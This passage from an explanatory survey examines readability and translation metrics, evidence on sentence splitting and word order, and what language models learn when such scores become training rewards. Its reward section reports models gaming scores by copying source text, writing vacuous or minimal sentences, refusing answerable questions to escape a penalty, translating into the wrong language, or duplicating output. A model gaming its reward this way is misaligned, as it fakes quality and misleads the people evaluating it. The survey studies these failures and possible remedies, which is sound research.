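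Parsers can add to the problem. The Japanese particle "wa" marks the topic of a sentence and can replace the particle that would show whether a noun is the subject or the object. *Can Language Models Learn Typologically Implausible Languages?* (2025) reports that this caused parsing errors, which required extra rules to handle. *On Difficulties of Cross-Lingual Transfer with Order Differences* (2018) suggests that a parser trained on English may still favour having the verb in the middle when used on another language.

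### Direct tests of current scores

Direct evidence that current simplicity or fluency scores penalise legitimate word orders is thin. The closest test comes from Hu, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Are LLM-based Evaluators Confusing NLG Quality Criteria?*. They altered 1,000 texts in 18 ways and had GPT-3.5 rate the originals and the altered versions from 1 to 5. One alteration inverted sentences, producing results such as "Better than Apple are other brands". Another changed active sentences to passive, and a third added relative clauses to make the sentences more complex. The average ratings fell by these amounts:

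| Alteration | Fluency | Grammaticality | Simplicity | Readability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inversion | 1.30 | 1.48 | 0.61 | 1.31 |
| Passive voice | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.27 | 0.44 |
| Complex sentences | 0.66 | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.62 |

Hu and colleagues intended inversion to make the text less fluent, so the lower fluency and readability ratings are not a fault. But they didn't expect it to affect grammaticality or simplicity. GPT-3.5 lowered its grammaticality rating more than any other, and lowered its simplicity rating slightly more for inversion than for the added relative clauses.

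But some of the inversions were very awkward. "Brian Josh will call after work" is hard to follow without a comma, and the surrounding text gave no reason for that order, so a good judge might mark it down too. GPT-3.5 is an old model, and we can't tell from these ratings how current models would rate a fronted object that suits its context.

Two other tests of word order don't isolate the choice between two correct orders. *DEMETR* (2022) shuffles the words of a translation to see whether a score detects the damage. *AskQE* (2025), which evaluates translations by question answering, includes reorderings meant to preserve the meaning, but one of its two sample reorderings also changes "we will develop" to the passive.

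## Do short sentences and standard word order help readers?

Easy texts tend to have short sentences, and simplicity measures rely on this. But a developer who uses such a measure to improve a system needs something stronger, which is that shortening the sentences of a hard text makes it easier. The full argument goes like this:

- Easy texts tend to have short sentences.
- The short sentences are part of the reason why those texts are easy.
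- Shortening the sentences of a hard text takes away nothing that helps the reader.
- Therefore, shortening its sentences makes it easier.

The same argument applies to canonical word order. Its starting point is sound, but the two steps in the middle are much weaker.

### What a correlation leaves open

Vajjala and Meurers (2016), in *Readability-based Sentence Ranking for Evaluating Text Simplification*, paired sentences from English Wikipedia with their counterparts in Simple English Wikipedia. The original had the higher Flesch-Kincaid grade in 72% of these pairs, and in about 70% of pairs from news articles that teachers had rewritten for language learners. The formula therefore distinguishes simplified text from the original much better than chance, but Vajjala and Meurers warn that changing the features it counts won't necessarily make a text more readable.

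Defenders of readability formulas often go further and claim causation. In *The Principles of Readability*, DuBay (2004) calls words and sentences "the first causes of reading difficulty". In *Conceptual and Empirical Bases of Readability Formulas*, Anderson and Davison (1986) argue that the main cause is usually the reader's lack of knowledge about the subject. Texts on unfamiliar subjects also tend to have rare words and long sentences.

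They illustrate this with an experiment in which Americans and Indians read a letter about an Indian wedding. The only words likely to be new to the Americans were "sari" and "dhoti", and neither was important in the letter. But a vocabulary test on those two words would have predicted very well how much each person understood, because it would have shown who knew about Indian weddings. Teaching the Americans the two words would hardly have helped them understand the letter.

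A simple model shows how this works for sentence length. Suppose that a text's difficulty D depends on its average sentence length L and on how unfamiliar its subject is, U:

> D = aL + bU

Suppose also that, in existing texts, U rises by s on average for each extra word of sentence length. A researcher who compares those texts will find that difficulty rises by a + bs per extra word. An editor who shortens the sentences changes L but not U, so difficulty falls by only a for each word cut from sentence length. If a is zero, sentence length can still predict difficulty well, but shortening the sentences doesn't make the text easier.

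The predictions are also less accurate for a particular class or reader than the published correlations imply. Anderson and Davison cite a 1966 study in which features of the text explained 80 to 85% of the variation in students' scores, across texts that varied widely in difficulty. When other researchers repeated the study with seventh-graders and texts suitable for seventh grade, the features explained only 20 to 40%.

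### Do people prefer split sentences?

In *The Fewer Splits are Better*, Nomoto (2023) asked people whether splitting a sentence makes it easier to understand. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a crowdsourcing site, read 221 complex sentences, each with a two-sentence and a three-sentence version. Seven self-reported native English speakers with a college degree judged each item. People had written the three-sentence versions and about half of the two-sentence ones, and the language model BART had written the rest.

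The workers chose the two-sentence version over the original in 65 to 67% of their answers, and the three-sentence version in 61 to 62%. When they compared the two split versions, they chose two sentences in 58% of their answers and three in 40%.

Nomoto then used a Bayesian logistic regression to investigate what influenced the choice between two and three sentences. This method starts from the assumption that each feature's effect is probably close to zero, then uses the answers to update it. The model had 18 features, including the number of sentences, the Flesch-Kincaid grade, SAMSA and the workers' ratings of fluency. Removing a feature and measuring how much worse the predictions become gives an idea of how much that feature matters.

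In a reduced model with the six most useful features, removing the number of sentences lowered the measure of predictive accuracy by 8.1, with a standard error of 4.2. Removing fluency lowered it by 64.1. In the full model, removing the number of sentences lowered it by only 0.3, and removing SAMSA slightly improved it. Nomoto sees clear evidence that two sentences are more readable than three. The workers' choices support that, but the regression suggests they were mostly reacting to how natural the text sounded. One three-sentence version, about a footballer, starts every sentence with his full name.

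These sentences may also have been unusually easy to split. The sentence about the footballer lists his clubs, joined by "and" and "as well as", so splitting it doesn't lose a reason or a contrast. Nomoto also measured which version people preferred, without testing what they understood.

### What happens to comprehension?

Some of the best evidence against using the Flesch-Kincaid formula as a guide to rewriting comes from the US Navy. Duffy and U'Ren (1982), in *The Role of Word Difficulty and Sentence Length in Text Comprehension*, rewrote eight passages from a standard reading test with easier words, shorter sentences, or both. Each shortened sentence had to be a simple sentence with at most two phrases. The writers could add pronouns and connectives to keep the story flowing, so they took far more care than a system that only adds full stops.

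They gave these passages to male Navy recruits, most of them aged 17 to 20, in several experiments. In two of these, everyone answered every question, so Duffy and U'Ren could also calculate how the grades of the eight passages correlated with the number of correct answers:

| Version | Words per sentence | Grade | Correlation, questions shown before reading | Correlation, questions shown only afterwards |
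|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 21.3 | 11.5 | −0.70 | −0.57 |
| Easier words | 22.0 | 10.1 | −0.20 | −0.07 |
| Shorter sentences | 9.8 | 7.3 | −0.65 | −0.68 |
| Both | 10.2 | 5.5 | −0.77 | −0.84 |

Recruits clearly did worse on passages with higher grade levels, except in the version with easier words. There were only eight passages, but someone who saw only these correlations could reasonably conclude that lowering a passage's grade level would help.

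Simplifying the text mostly didn't help readers in three experiments by Duffy and U'Ren. When 230 recruits saw the questions before reading, shortening the sentences had no significant effect, and easier words raised the share of correct answers only from 60.0% to 63.3%. The second experiment tested 571 recruits under time pressure, in case slow reading had hidden a benefit. Among the weaker and average readers, those given the version with only the sentences shortened scored lowest, though not significantly so. In the third, 124 recruits had to fill in every fifth word of two passages. Simplifying both the words and the sentences raised their scores by 1.5 percentage points, which was not significant either.

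The exception was a test in which 244 recruits had to answer from memory, without knowing the questions in advance. Easier words raised the scores of the weaker half by 13%. Shorter sentences also seemed to help this group a little, but the difference was not significant. The effect of easier words is hard to interpret, because the questions used easier words too.

These experiments don't rule out a small benefit from shorter sentences. But shortening the sentences lowered the average grade level by more than four years, and a benefit close to that size should have been visible. Using easier words lowered the grade level the least, but it was the only change that helped.

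Green and Olsen (1986), in *Preferences for and Comprehension of Original and Readability-Adapted Materials*, tested 58 second-graders on two published stories and on versions that textbook publishers had adapted to suit readability formulas. Similarly, the children understood both about equally well, answering 55% of the questions correctly after reading an original and 56% after reading an adaptation. They preferred the originals by almost three to two, even though about twice as many children called the original harder as called the adaptation harder. The adaptations also left out details and whole episodes, so the study did not isolate the effect of splitting sentences.

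Davison and Kantor (1982) compared four texts with adaptations for less skilled readers and concluded that some changes, such as splitting complex sentences, had made the text harder to understand. In their view, the best adaptations came from people who wrote conscientiously and didn't try to hit a readability formula's target. They based these conclusions on their own analysis of the texts and didn't test readers.

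### The missing "because"

A split can do harm by removing the words that connect ideas. The mechanical split of the committee's sentence leaves the fragment "Because the costs were high." An easy way to fix the grammar is to delete "because", along with the "and" that starts the next sentence:

> The committee rejected the proposal. The costs were high. The members asked the mayor to write a new plan before the summer.

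The grade improves slightly, from 4.74 to 4.43, but the reader now has to work out how the costs relate to the rejection. Most people would guess that the costs were the reason for it. Without "because", though, the text could also mean that rejecting the proposal turned out to be expensive.

Losing "although" can be worse. If "The committee rejected the proposal although the costs were low" is split without the connective, it becomes "The committee rejected the proposal. The costs were low." A reader might take the low costs as the reason for the rejection, perhaps because they made the plan look unrealistic, when the writer meant that they counted in its favour.

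A writer can split the sentence and keep the reason, for example by writing "This was because the costs were high." That version has a grade of 4.65, so the formula gives a slightly better score to the version that leaves the reason out.

Anderson and Davison describe several experiments on short sentences that leave out the conjunction linking them. Their own example is "I moved the switch. The lights went off." Moving the switch may have turned the lights off, or the speaker may have moved it because they had gone off. In a 1984 study by Irwin and Pulver, fifth- and eighth-graders understood reversible relations like this better when a conjunction made them explicit, even though the sentences were longer. The benefit did not depend on how well the children read.

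Clearer explanations can help readers even when they raise a text's reading level. Anderson and Davison also report that Beck and colleagues revised two stories for third-graders by clarifying pronouns, unfamiliar ideas and the relations between events. The reading level rose by one grade, and both stronger and weaker readers remembered more of the central events. In another study, Charrow and Charrow rewrote instructions for American juries. Shortening the words and sentences didn't improve what people remembered, and sometimes made it worse, but rewriting the instructions to bring out their meaning improved it with little change in reading level. For example, they replaced an obscure 17-word definition of contributory negligence with a sentence of the same length explaining that the plaintiff "actually helped cause his own injury".

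In the original version of one of Green and Olsen's stories, the big hippos wait every morning for Little Hippo to wake "so they could take care of him". The adaptation puts "They wanted to take care of him" in a separate sentence, so a child has to infer that this is why they were waiting. Green and Olsen argue that a child who misses this will find it harder to see why all the attention later annoys Little Hippo. One of their comprehension questions asked why the hippos always waited. Across all the questions on this story, children got 47% right after the original and 50% after the adaptation, so they may often fill such gaps.

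### Does standard word order help?

The effect of word order depends on the surrounding text and on the reader. According to Anderson and Davison, people in several experiments read passive sentences faster and understood them more accurately when the preceding text had mentioned the subject. An example is the second sentence in "The mayor sent a proposal. It was rejected by the committee."

Young readers can have trouble when a subordinate clause comes first. Irwin and Pulver compared "Because Mexico allowed slavery, many Americans and their slaves moved to Mexico" with a version that put the "because" clause last. Third- and fifth-graders found the first version harder, though Irwin and Pulver had expected it to be easier because it gives the cause before the effect. Older readers had no trouble with it. The careful rewrite of the committee's sentence, "The plan cost too much, so the committee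 turned it down," avoids this difficulty by putting the cause in a main clause.

The likely explanation is that a reader has to hold an opening clause in memory until the main clause arrives. Older adults, whose working memory is often weaker, found it harder to paraphrase sentences such as "What I did interested my grandchildren" than sentences with the clause at the end. The difficulty was smaller when the opening clause contained the most important information in the passage. Young adults read "That the traffic in this town is unregulated bothers me" as easily as the version beginning "It bothers me". They slowed down only when the opening clause contained a pronoun that they also had to interpret.

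These experiments give some reason to use the default word order for children and older people, or when a sentence already puts a heavy load on memory. None of them tested fronted objects like "This proposal the committee rejected", so the results for passives and opening clauses may not apply to those.

### Who does benefit?

Splitting may help weak readers. Anderson and Davison mention preliminary results in which all but the weakest third of seventh-graders understood texts with long sentences as well as texts with short ones. But Irwin and Pulver found that sentence length affected good and poor readers similarly. Mesmer, Hiebert and colleagues (2022) found that the relationship between sentence length and comprehension varied with school grade and subject, which is a problem for any formula that gives sentence length a fixed weight.

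It is also unclear how long a sentence has to be before splitting it helps. Duffy and U'Ren describe a 1962 experiment by Coleman with a section of a psychology textbook. One version averaged 38.6 words per sentence and the other 15.4, but the difference in comprehension was only marginally significant. When Duffy and U'Ren themselves cut sentence length from 21 words to 10, they found no reliable benefit. They accept that simplification can help in extreme cases, where the sentences are very complex, many of the words are unfamiliar, and the task requires more than looking something up. The case for splitting a 40-word sentence is therefore stronger than the case for splitting a 20-word one.

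For people learning a second language, vocabulary may matter more. *Right at My Level* (Jeong, Park and Yu, 2026) cites research showing that learners need to know 95 to 98% of the words in a text to read it fluently. The paper therefore instructs language models to use easier words and keep the number of sentences the same. Adding explanations can also help. Nomoto cites a 1991 study in which second-language students did better on comprehension questions after reading versions lengthened with extra information.

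Simplifying texts with a language model can improve comprehension, at least when the model does more than split sentences. Guidroz, Ardila and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-based Text Simplification and its Effect on User Comprehension and Cognitive Load*, randomly assigned 4,563 people to read original texts, simplified ones or both. The 31 texts covered six subject areas, and the study excluded people with a background in the subject they would read about. Gemini 1.5 Flash simplified the texts, using a prompt that the researchers had tuned to improve readability without losing or adding information. They didn't use Flesch-Kincaid to tune the prompt, partly because changes in the Flesch-Kincaid grade had correlated only weakly with human ratings of how easy a text was to understand.

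People who read the simplified texts answered 48.2% of the questions correctly, compared with 44.3% for the originals. The gain was 14.6 percentage points for biomedical articles, 5.5 for finance, 3.8 for aerospace and computer science, and 3.5 for law. The overall gain was about the same when people could not look back at the text.

The question with the biggest gain, 38 percentage points, was about a passage on lung disease. Gemini turned the passage's four sentences into seven, but also explained "emphysema" and "fibrosis" and linked the ideas with "since" and "however". The experiment tested all these changes together, so it doesn't show how much the shorter sentences contributed.

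Readers of the simplified texts also felt more confident, even in biology and literature, where correct answers did not increase notably. Guidroz and colleagues conclude that confidence is a poor proxy for comprehension. This is also a reason for caution about Nomoto's result, since people may prefer a split sentence without understanding it better.

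## What does a model learn when such a score becomes its reward?

A model trained on a score learns to produce more of whatever its higher-scoring outputs have in common. That may be better writing, but it may also be copied text, missing content or sentences too vague to be wrong.

### How the training works

Most recent experiments use Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, an algorithm that *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for training a language model on mathematics problems. Each step has four parts:

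1. The model writes a group of different outputs for the same prompt, often eight.
2. A program computes a reward for each output.
3. Each output gets an advantage, which is its reward relative to the rest of the group.
4. The program adjusts the model so that outputs with a positive advantage become more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

The formula for the advantage is

> advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

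Suppose four answers have rewards of 0.5, 0.75, 0.75 and 1. The average is 0.75 and the standard deviation is about 0.18, so the advantages are −1.4, 0, 0 and 1.4. Training moves the model towards the fourth answer and away from the first.

Training uses only the score differences within a group, so it doesn't correct a fault that every output shares, and a model is unlikely to learn a shortcut that never appears in its outputs. The standard version gives every word of an output the same advantage, so a copied sentence becomes more likely whenever it appears in a high-scoring answer.

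An older algorithm, PPO, trains a second model to predict rewards. GRPO uses the group average instead, which saves memory, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains. To try to stop the model drifting into strange outputs, developers often add a KL penalty, which grows as the model's word probabilities move away from those it had before training.

### Why a reward for supported sentences favours copying

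*Copying Is Not Grounding* (Pham, Vu and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed study of such a shortcut. It examines systems that answer a question from passages found by a search. The prompt told the models to answer in their own words, using only what the passages stated.

The reward was a source-based score: the share of an answer's sentences that a checking model marked as supported by the passages. Pham and colleagues call a sentence "copied" if at least half of its words belong to runs of five or more words taken from the passages, and "authored" otherwise.

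Suppose that an answer has n sentences and that a share ρ of them are copied. Let s_c be the share of copied sentences that the checker accepts, and s_a the share of authored ones. The answer then has nρs_c supported copied sentences and n(1 − ρ)s_a supported authored ones. Dividing the total by n gives the reward:

> R = ρs_c + (1 − ρ)s_a = s_a + ρ(s_c − s_a)

If the checker accepts copied sentences more often than authored ones, s_c − s_a is positive and R rises with ρ. Each sentence the model copies instead of writing adds (s_c − s_a)/n to the reward on average, even though the model's own sentences are no more reliable than before.

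The gap was large for Qwen3.5-9B, a model with nine billion parameters. On ASQA, a set of factual questions that call for long answers, the checker rejected 15.3% of the sentences the model authored and 4.2% of those it copied. A sentence counts as copied if at least half of it comes from the passages, so it can still contain a mistake. With those rates, R = 0.847 + 0.111ρ.

The checker is partly right about this. In a collection of 131,087 sentences labelled by people, 12.2% of authored sentences contained errors, compared with 1.9% of copied ones.

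Selecting answers by reward can increase copying even before training. When Pham and colleagues had each model write eight answers and kept the one with the highest reward, copying rose for every model and every set of questions they tried.

### What the training did

They then trained Qwen3.5-9B on this reward with plain GRPO, with GRPO and a KL penalty, and with a reward that subtracted points for copying. These are the results on ASQA:

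| Training | Reward | Words copied | Words per answer | Refusals | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.1% | 38.8% | 74 | 6.1% | 45.5% |
| GRPO | 98.9% | 72.8% | 14 | 0.0% | 27.6% |
| GRPO with KL penalty | 92.3% | 39.2% | 60 | 14.7% | 41.8% |
| GRPO with copy penalty | 92.0% | 11.8% | 37 | 64.5% | 20.2% |

Exact match is the share of the expected short answers that appear in the model's text. Plain GRPO brought the reward close to its maximum, but the answers became much less useful. After training, 81% of them contained no authored sentence, up from 15%.

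Copying explains only part of the increase. At the rates above, an answer made entirely of copied sentences would score about 95.8%, but the trained model scored 98.9%. Writing less can also raise the reward. An answer with two supported sentences and one unsupported sentence gets a reward of 2/3, and deleting the unsupported sentence raises it to 1.

Llama-3.1-8B learned a different shortcut from the same reward. Its copying fell from 45.5% to 4.6%, and its answers shrank to about eight words. Its most frequent sentences included "A film was made." and "A song was released." Any passage about a film supports the first. The reward reached 99.8%, while exact match fell from 35.2% to 0.5%. The equation for R therefore shows one easy way to raise the reward, but a model may learn another.

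### Why the penalties didn't solve it

The KL penalty kept copying at its original level, but refusals more than doubled and the answers became shorter. Pham and colleagues call a sentence vacuous if the checker accepts it when given the question but not the passages. Among the supported sentences that the model wrote itself, the share of vacuous ones also rose, from 21.5% to 28.5%.

Some of these refusals were justified. Across all tests, 79% of refusals by models trained with the KL penalty were on questions the passages didn't answer. The copy penalty is harder to defend, since 47% of refusals by models trained with it were on questions the passages at least partly answered.

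The researchers set the copy penalty to match the difference between s_c and s_a, so that a copied sentence would score no higher than an authored one. The penalty was small, at only 0.071 points for an answer that Qwen3.5-9B copied in full. A refusal contains no copied text, so it avoided the penalty. The model scored 92% while refusing most questions, which it could only have done if the checker accepted most of its refusals. Refusing was therefore a safe alternative once copying no longer had an advantage.

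Another training method, DPO, also raised copying, to 53.4%. It learns from pairs of answers, favouring the one with the higher reward. Even when the two answers in each pair had copied about equally, copying rose to 44.9%.

Part of the problem is that GRPO assigns the advantage to the whole answer. Among the sentences whose probability GRPO would have changed, it would have raised the probability of 75.5% of the informative, supported sentences that the model had written itself, 72.0% of the copied sentences, 58.8% of the vacuous ones and only 20.7% of the unsupported ones. It was good at discouraging unsupported sentences, but it barely distinguished useful support from copying.

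### Giving credit to individual sentences

Their remedy, Authored-Sentence Credit, scores each sentence separately. A sentence earns credit only if it passes three tests:

- It isn't copied, so less than half of it comes from long verbatim matches.
- It isn't vacuous, so the checker doesn't accept it from the question alone.
- The passages support it, so the checker gives it a probability p above 0.5.

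The credit for a sentence that passes is

> credit = 1 − ln(p) / ln(0.5)

This rises from 0 at p = 0.5 to 1 at p = 1. A sentence with p = 0.9 earns 0.85, so the model earns more for sentences the checker is more certain about. A sentence that fails any test earns 0.

The method then compares each sentence's credit with the credit of all the sentences in the group of answers, using the same formula as GRPO. A copied, vacuous or unsupported sentence gets 0, the lowest possible credit, so its advantage can never be positive, however good the rest of its answer is. Its advantage is negative if any sentence in the group earns credit.

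Pham and colleagues tested this on four models and five sets of questions, three of which played no part in training. A separate model judged whether the authored sentences were supported. These are the averages for Qwen3.5-9B over the five sets:

| Training | Authored sentences with errors | Supported authored sentences per answer | Words per answer | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.7% | 2.17 | 97 | 4.9% |
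| GRPO with KL penalty | 3.9% | 2.03 | 83 | 23.3% |
| GRPO with copy penalty | 0.9% | 1.22 | 29 | 79.7% |
| Authored-Sentence Credit | 2.9% | 3.04 | 109 | 0.2% |

The copy penalty produced by far the lowest error rate because the model wrote hardly anything. Sentence-level credit reduced errors per authored sentence by a median of 38% across all 20 combinations of model and question set, and increased the number of supported authored sentences per answer by a median of 46%.

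People confirmed the drop in errors in one of these combinations, finding 24.8% of the trained Llama-3.1-8B's sentences unsupported, compared with 33.2% before training. The effect on answers as a whole was smaller. Two language models used as judges rated the trained model's answers about equal to the original's. Human annotators preferred the new answers in 22 of 75 pairs and the old ones in 12, with no preference in the rest. But the judges clearly preferred the original model to the one trained with the KL penalty, even though the KL-penalty model had the highest average reward in this comparison.

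Removing the copy test raised copying by Qwen3.5-9B above its original level. Removing the test for vacuous sentences raised the error rate on ExpertQA, a set of questions written by specialists, from 3.7% to 7.5%. Scoring sentences separately wasn't enough by itself, because a version that rewarded every supported sentence, copied or not, increased copying in all 20 combinations.

The copy test only matches words, so a close paraphrase counts as authored. This could matter in longer training, because the checker also accepts sentences more often when they stay close to the passages. Among sentences that weren't copied, it accepted 91% of the third that were most similar to a passage sentence and 75% of the least similar third. There is little sign so far that the models exploited this, since they wrote fewer near-copies after training than before in 17 of the 20 combinations.

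A clearer weakness is that the trained models answer some questions they should decline. In one comparison, the original models had rightly refused 181 questions because the passages didn't contain the answer, and a judge usually preferred those refusals to the trained models' attempts. The experiments also used models of at most nine billion parameters and only one training run for each rival method, so the exact differences between methods are less certain than the general pattern.

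### Fewer statements, fewer errors

Training can make a model look more accurate just by making it write less. In *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models*, Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025) observed this at Meta. They trained models to decide whether content broke a policy and to explain the decision. The reward depended on whether the decision matched a human label, so the explanation earned no reward.

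During training, the explanations shrank from about 250 words to fewer than 50. The measured rate of factual errors also fell, but the researchers attribute this largely to the shorter text, which contained fewer facts to get wrong. They found no improvement in how well the explanations reflected the policy.

Rewarding each sentence of an explanation can have the opposite problem. *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* (2026) describes training small models to reason about a text, with 1 point for each sentence the text supported and −1 for each it didn't. The models began to write correct steps that added no information, and the researchers had to penalize them. The vacuous sentences from Llama-3.1-8B were also a response to this kind of reward.

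### Translation into the wrong language

Tests on finished translations had already revealed the scores' weaknesses. In *Mending the Holes*, Liu and colleagues show what happens when a model is trained on these scores. They used GRPO with MetricX as the reward and no human translations. They call bad outputs that a quality estimator scores highly "holes."

They trained LLaMAX3-8B-Alpaca, a model that translates between about 100 languages, with three versions of the reward. The last column below gives spBLEU, a form of BLEU suited to many languages, for translations out of seven major languages:

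| Reward | Output in the wrong language | Average length in tokens | spBLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 7.7% | 83 | 15.7 |
| MetricX only | 92.4% | 40 | 1.5 |
| MetricX with a language check | 4.0% | 79 | 12.4 |
| MetricX with a language check and word alignment | 4.4% | 65 | 18.1 |
| Human translations | 0% | 62 | |

When MetricX was the only reward, the model almost stopped translating into the requested language. The researchers also report that some outputs repeated or paraphrased the source, but they don't say how many of the wrong-language outputs did this.

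A much smaller model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, learned to write its translation twice in every output. MetricX can also work with a reference, which it receives as extra text after the translation, so it treated the second copy as a reference that matched the first. The larger models in the study didn't learn to do this.

Mending the holes took several steps. If a language detector finds that the output is in the wrong language, the reward is −25, the lowest score on MetricX's scale. Otherwise,

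> reward = MetricX score + 20 × word alignment

Word alignment pairs words in the source with words of similar meaning in the translation. Precision is the share of the translation's words that have a partner, and recall is the share of the source's words that do. The reward uses their F-score. Added material lowers precision and missing material lowers recall, which explains why the final model's translations were much closer in length to human ones.

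But a model can also exploit word alignment, because an untranslated word matches itself perfectly. A model could therefore score well by mixing source words into the translation, and the language detector often missed such mixtures. The researchers added a second detector to find the foreign segments and hide them before computing the alignment.

The final reward produced better translations. From Azerbaijani to Portuguese, human evaluators preferred the trained model in 42% of cases and the original in 24%. From English to Kannada, the figures were 51% and 10%. Although training needed no human translations, the researchers still used them for evaluation. They chose the weight of 20 with spBLEU, which uses references, because they suspected that training had inflated the learned scores. Their caution seems justified, since xCOMET gave a slightly higher score to the model trained without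 word alignment, even though its translations were too long.

### Simplification and over-long output

A reward can also favour writing too much, as Ayguadé Domingo, Bott and Saggion (2026) found with SARI in *Reinforcement Learning for improving Large Language Models' Catalan text simplification capabilities*. They would have preferred a reference-free score, but none existed for Catalan simplification.

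SARI compares an output with both the source and one or more references. It looks at runs of one to four words and averages three parts:

> SARI = (ADD + KEEP + DELETE) / 3

ADD measures how well the words the system added match those added in the references. KEEP does the same for words retained from the source. Both are F-scores, so they penalize missing words as well as wrong ones. DELETE is the share of the system's deletions that were also made in the references. An unchanged output misses every addition but retains every source word kept in the references.

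The trained model, IberianLLM-7B-Instruct, often failed to stop after simplifying a sentence and kept generating text up to the length limit. The overlong output often had a higher SARI score than the same output cut off where the simplification ended. The extra words lowered the DELETE score, but some happened to match words in the reference, which raised the ADD and KEEP scores by more.

To prevent the model from learning to ramble, Ayguadé Domingo and colleagues used this reward:

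> reward = max(0, SARI/100 − copy deduction) × length factor

The length factor is 1 if the output is at most five words longer than the reference. For longer outputs, it is exp(−4 × extra words / reference length). With a 20-word reference, an output of 25 words keeps its full reward, but one of 26 words keeps only 30%. The factor doesn't penalise outputs that are too short. During training, the share of outputs that were too long fell from almost 50% to between 0 and 5%.

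The copy deduction subtracts 0.5 when the output is identical to the source but the reference isn't. This is a heavy penalty, since the model's average SARI score was just under 0.5 on this scale. The deduction was only a precaution, and the study doesn't report that the model had started to copy. The deduction wouldn't stop minimal edits, because changing a single word is enough to avoid it.

The training data was ASSET, a collection of English sentences with ten simplifications each. The researchers also trained separate models on Spanish and Catalan translations of it. They tested all the models in Catalan, on part of ASSET and on 304 sentences from iDEM, a collection simplified by experts:

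| Training data | SARI on ASSET | SARI on iDEM |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 47.75 | 43.31 |
| English | 50.41 | 44.50 |
| Spanish | 49.77 | 42.47 |
| Catalan | 50.42 | 42.82 |

The gains on ASSET are hard to interpret, because the same source sentence could appear in both the training and test data with different references. On iDEM, only the model trained in English improved significantly, by 1.2 points. Each version had only one training run, and nobody asked readers whether the results were simpler. But rambling had often raised the original model's score, so the comparison may understate the benefit of stopping it.

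### Shortcuts that researchers feared

Researchers were concerned about these rewards before GRPO was introduced. In *Factually Consistent Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Textual Entailment Feedback*, Roit, Ferret and colleagues (2023) trained a model to write one-sentence summaries of BBC news articles. The reward increased with a classifier's confidence that the article entailed the summary, meaning that the summary had to be true if the article was. They warned that a model could satisfy this reward by copying the article or saying less, and used a KL penalty to discourage both.

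They trained two versions, one with a weak KL penalty and one with a stronger penalty and more cautious sampling:

| Measure | Before training | Weak penalty | Strong penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailed, according to the classifier | 63.9% | 94.7% | 83.2% |
| Supported, according to people | 27.3% | 56.6% | 39.0% |
| Salient, according to people | 61.6% | 78.0% | 70.6% |
| Summary words found in the article | 68.9% | 75.0% | 72.1% |
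| Words per summary | 21.7 | 17.7 | 20.1 |
| ROUGE-1, overlap with the reference | 45.3 | 41.8 | 44.8 |

The summaries became shorter and a little closer to the article's wording, but there was no collapse like the one in the experiments by Pham and colleagues. People also judged that the summaries covered the important points better. The improvement was real, because with the weak penalty the classifier's scores and the human ratings both rose by about 30 percentage points, although the classifier's scores were much higher overall.

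The fall in ROUGE doesn't necessarily mean that the summaries lost information. People found only 23.6% of the reference summaries fully supported by the articles, so a more accurate summary should sometimes match them less well. The measured loss of informativeness was small in this experiment, though it was reasonable to fear a trade-off with consistency. The loss was possibly small because the model can't raise the score of a one-sentence summary by dropping whole sentences.

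Training on translation scores doesn't always go wrong either. *Reference-Free Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning for MT* (Garcia-Estrada, Escolano and Fonallosa, 2026) applied GRPO to NLLB-200, a model built only for translation. The reward was the average of CometKiwi and LaBSE, which measures how similar in meaning two sentences in different languages are. In all 13 languages tested, the translations overlapped more with human references, which the reward didn't use. For Traditional Chinese, which improved most, people preferred the trained model's translation in 68% of cases and the original model's in 8%. They had no clear preference in the three other languages with human ratings.

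This is surprising because LaBSE gives its highest possible score to an unchanged source. NLLB-200 rarely returns the source, though, so GRPO probably had little copying to reinforce. By contrast, 7.7% of LLaMAX's output was in the wrong language before training. Garcia-Estrada and colleagues also trained only a small set of added weights, which they think kept the model from drifting. Changing the strength of the KL penalty, or removing it, made little difference.

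The researchers suspect reward hacking only in Yoruba, where the larger of their two models gained slightly on overlap with references but lost on a learned reference-based score. The differences were tiny, so this is weak evidence. They did observe a collapse in Tibetan during a longer run of 10,000 steps. The candidate translations all began to receive nearly the same reward, so the standard deviation in the GRPO formula was close to zero. Dividing by it turned trivial differences in reward into large changes to the model, and the translations became almost useless. The model had improved earlier in the run, so the researchers recommend checking it regularly on separate data and keeping the best version.

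## What can be said in general about optimising an imperfect score?

Training on a flawed score ruined some models and improved others. Several general results help explain the difference. Most apply to any optimised measure, not just scores for text, but each rests on assumptions that a particular score may not meet.

### The output with the highest score

A text generator takes a source x, rates possible outputs y, and returns one with a high rating. A reference-free score also takes x and y and returns a rating. In *On the Limitations of Reference-Free Evaluations of Generated Text*, Deutsch, Dror and Roth point out that this makes the score a text generator too. Its output is

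> g(x) = the y with the highest score M(x, y)

No system can beat g on that score, so the best possible system is a good enough search for the top-scoring output. With a reference-based score, a system can't run this search because it doesn't have the reference.

For some scores, the output with the best score is obvious. BLEU against the source is highest when the output is an exact copy of the source. The Flesch-Kincaid grade, where lower means simpler, reaches its minimum of −3.4 for any text of one-syllable words with a full stop after each.

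Learned scores require an actual search, and Deutsch and colleagues tried three:

- Prism-src rates a translation by how probable a translation model finds it, so they had that model write the translation.
- For COMET-QE, they had an existing system write several translations and kept the one with the highest score.
- QuestEval checks whether an article and its summary answer the same questions. They built each summary by repeatedly adding the article sentence that raised the score most.

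Each search outscored every system in the comparison. From German to English, it reached 0.478 on COMET-QE, while the best competing system had 0.347. But the same outputs often got average or worse reference-based scores. No people judged the outputs, so their true quality is uncertain, but some contain clear mistakes. For example, the German word "Kater" can mean a cat or a hangover. Prism-src gave −0.4 to a translation in which a man with a hangover "has only one powerful cat", higher than the −1.6 it gave the correct human version.

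The researchers then treated each score's top output as a reference and measured how closely other systems' outputs resembled it. Resemblance correlated with the score at 0.95 for Prism-src, 0.92 for COMET-QE and 0.88 for QuestEval. They conclude that a reference-free score favours systems similar to the model inside it and can penalise better ones. On Prism-src, only one German-to-English system scored below the human translations.

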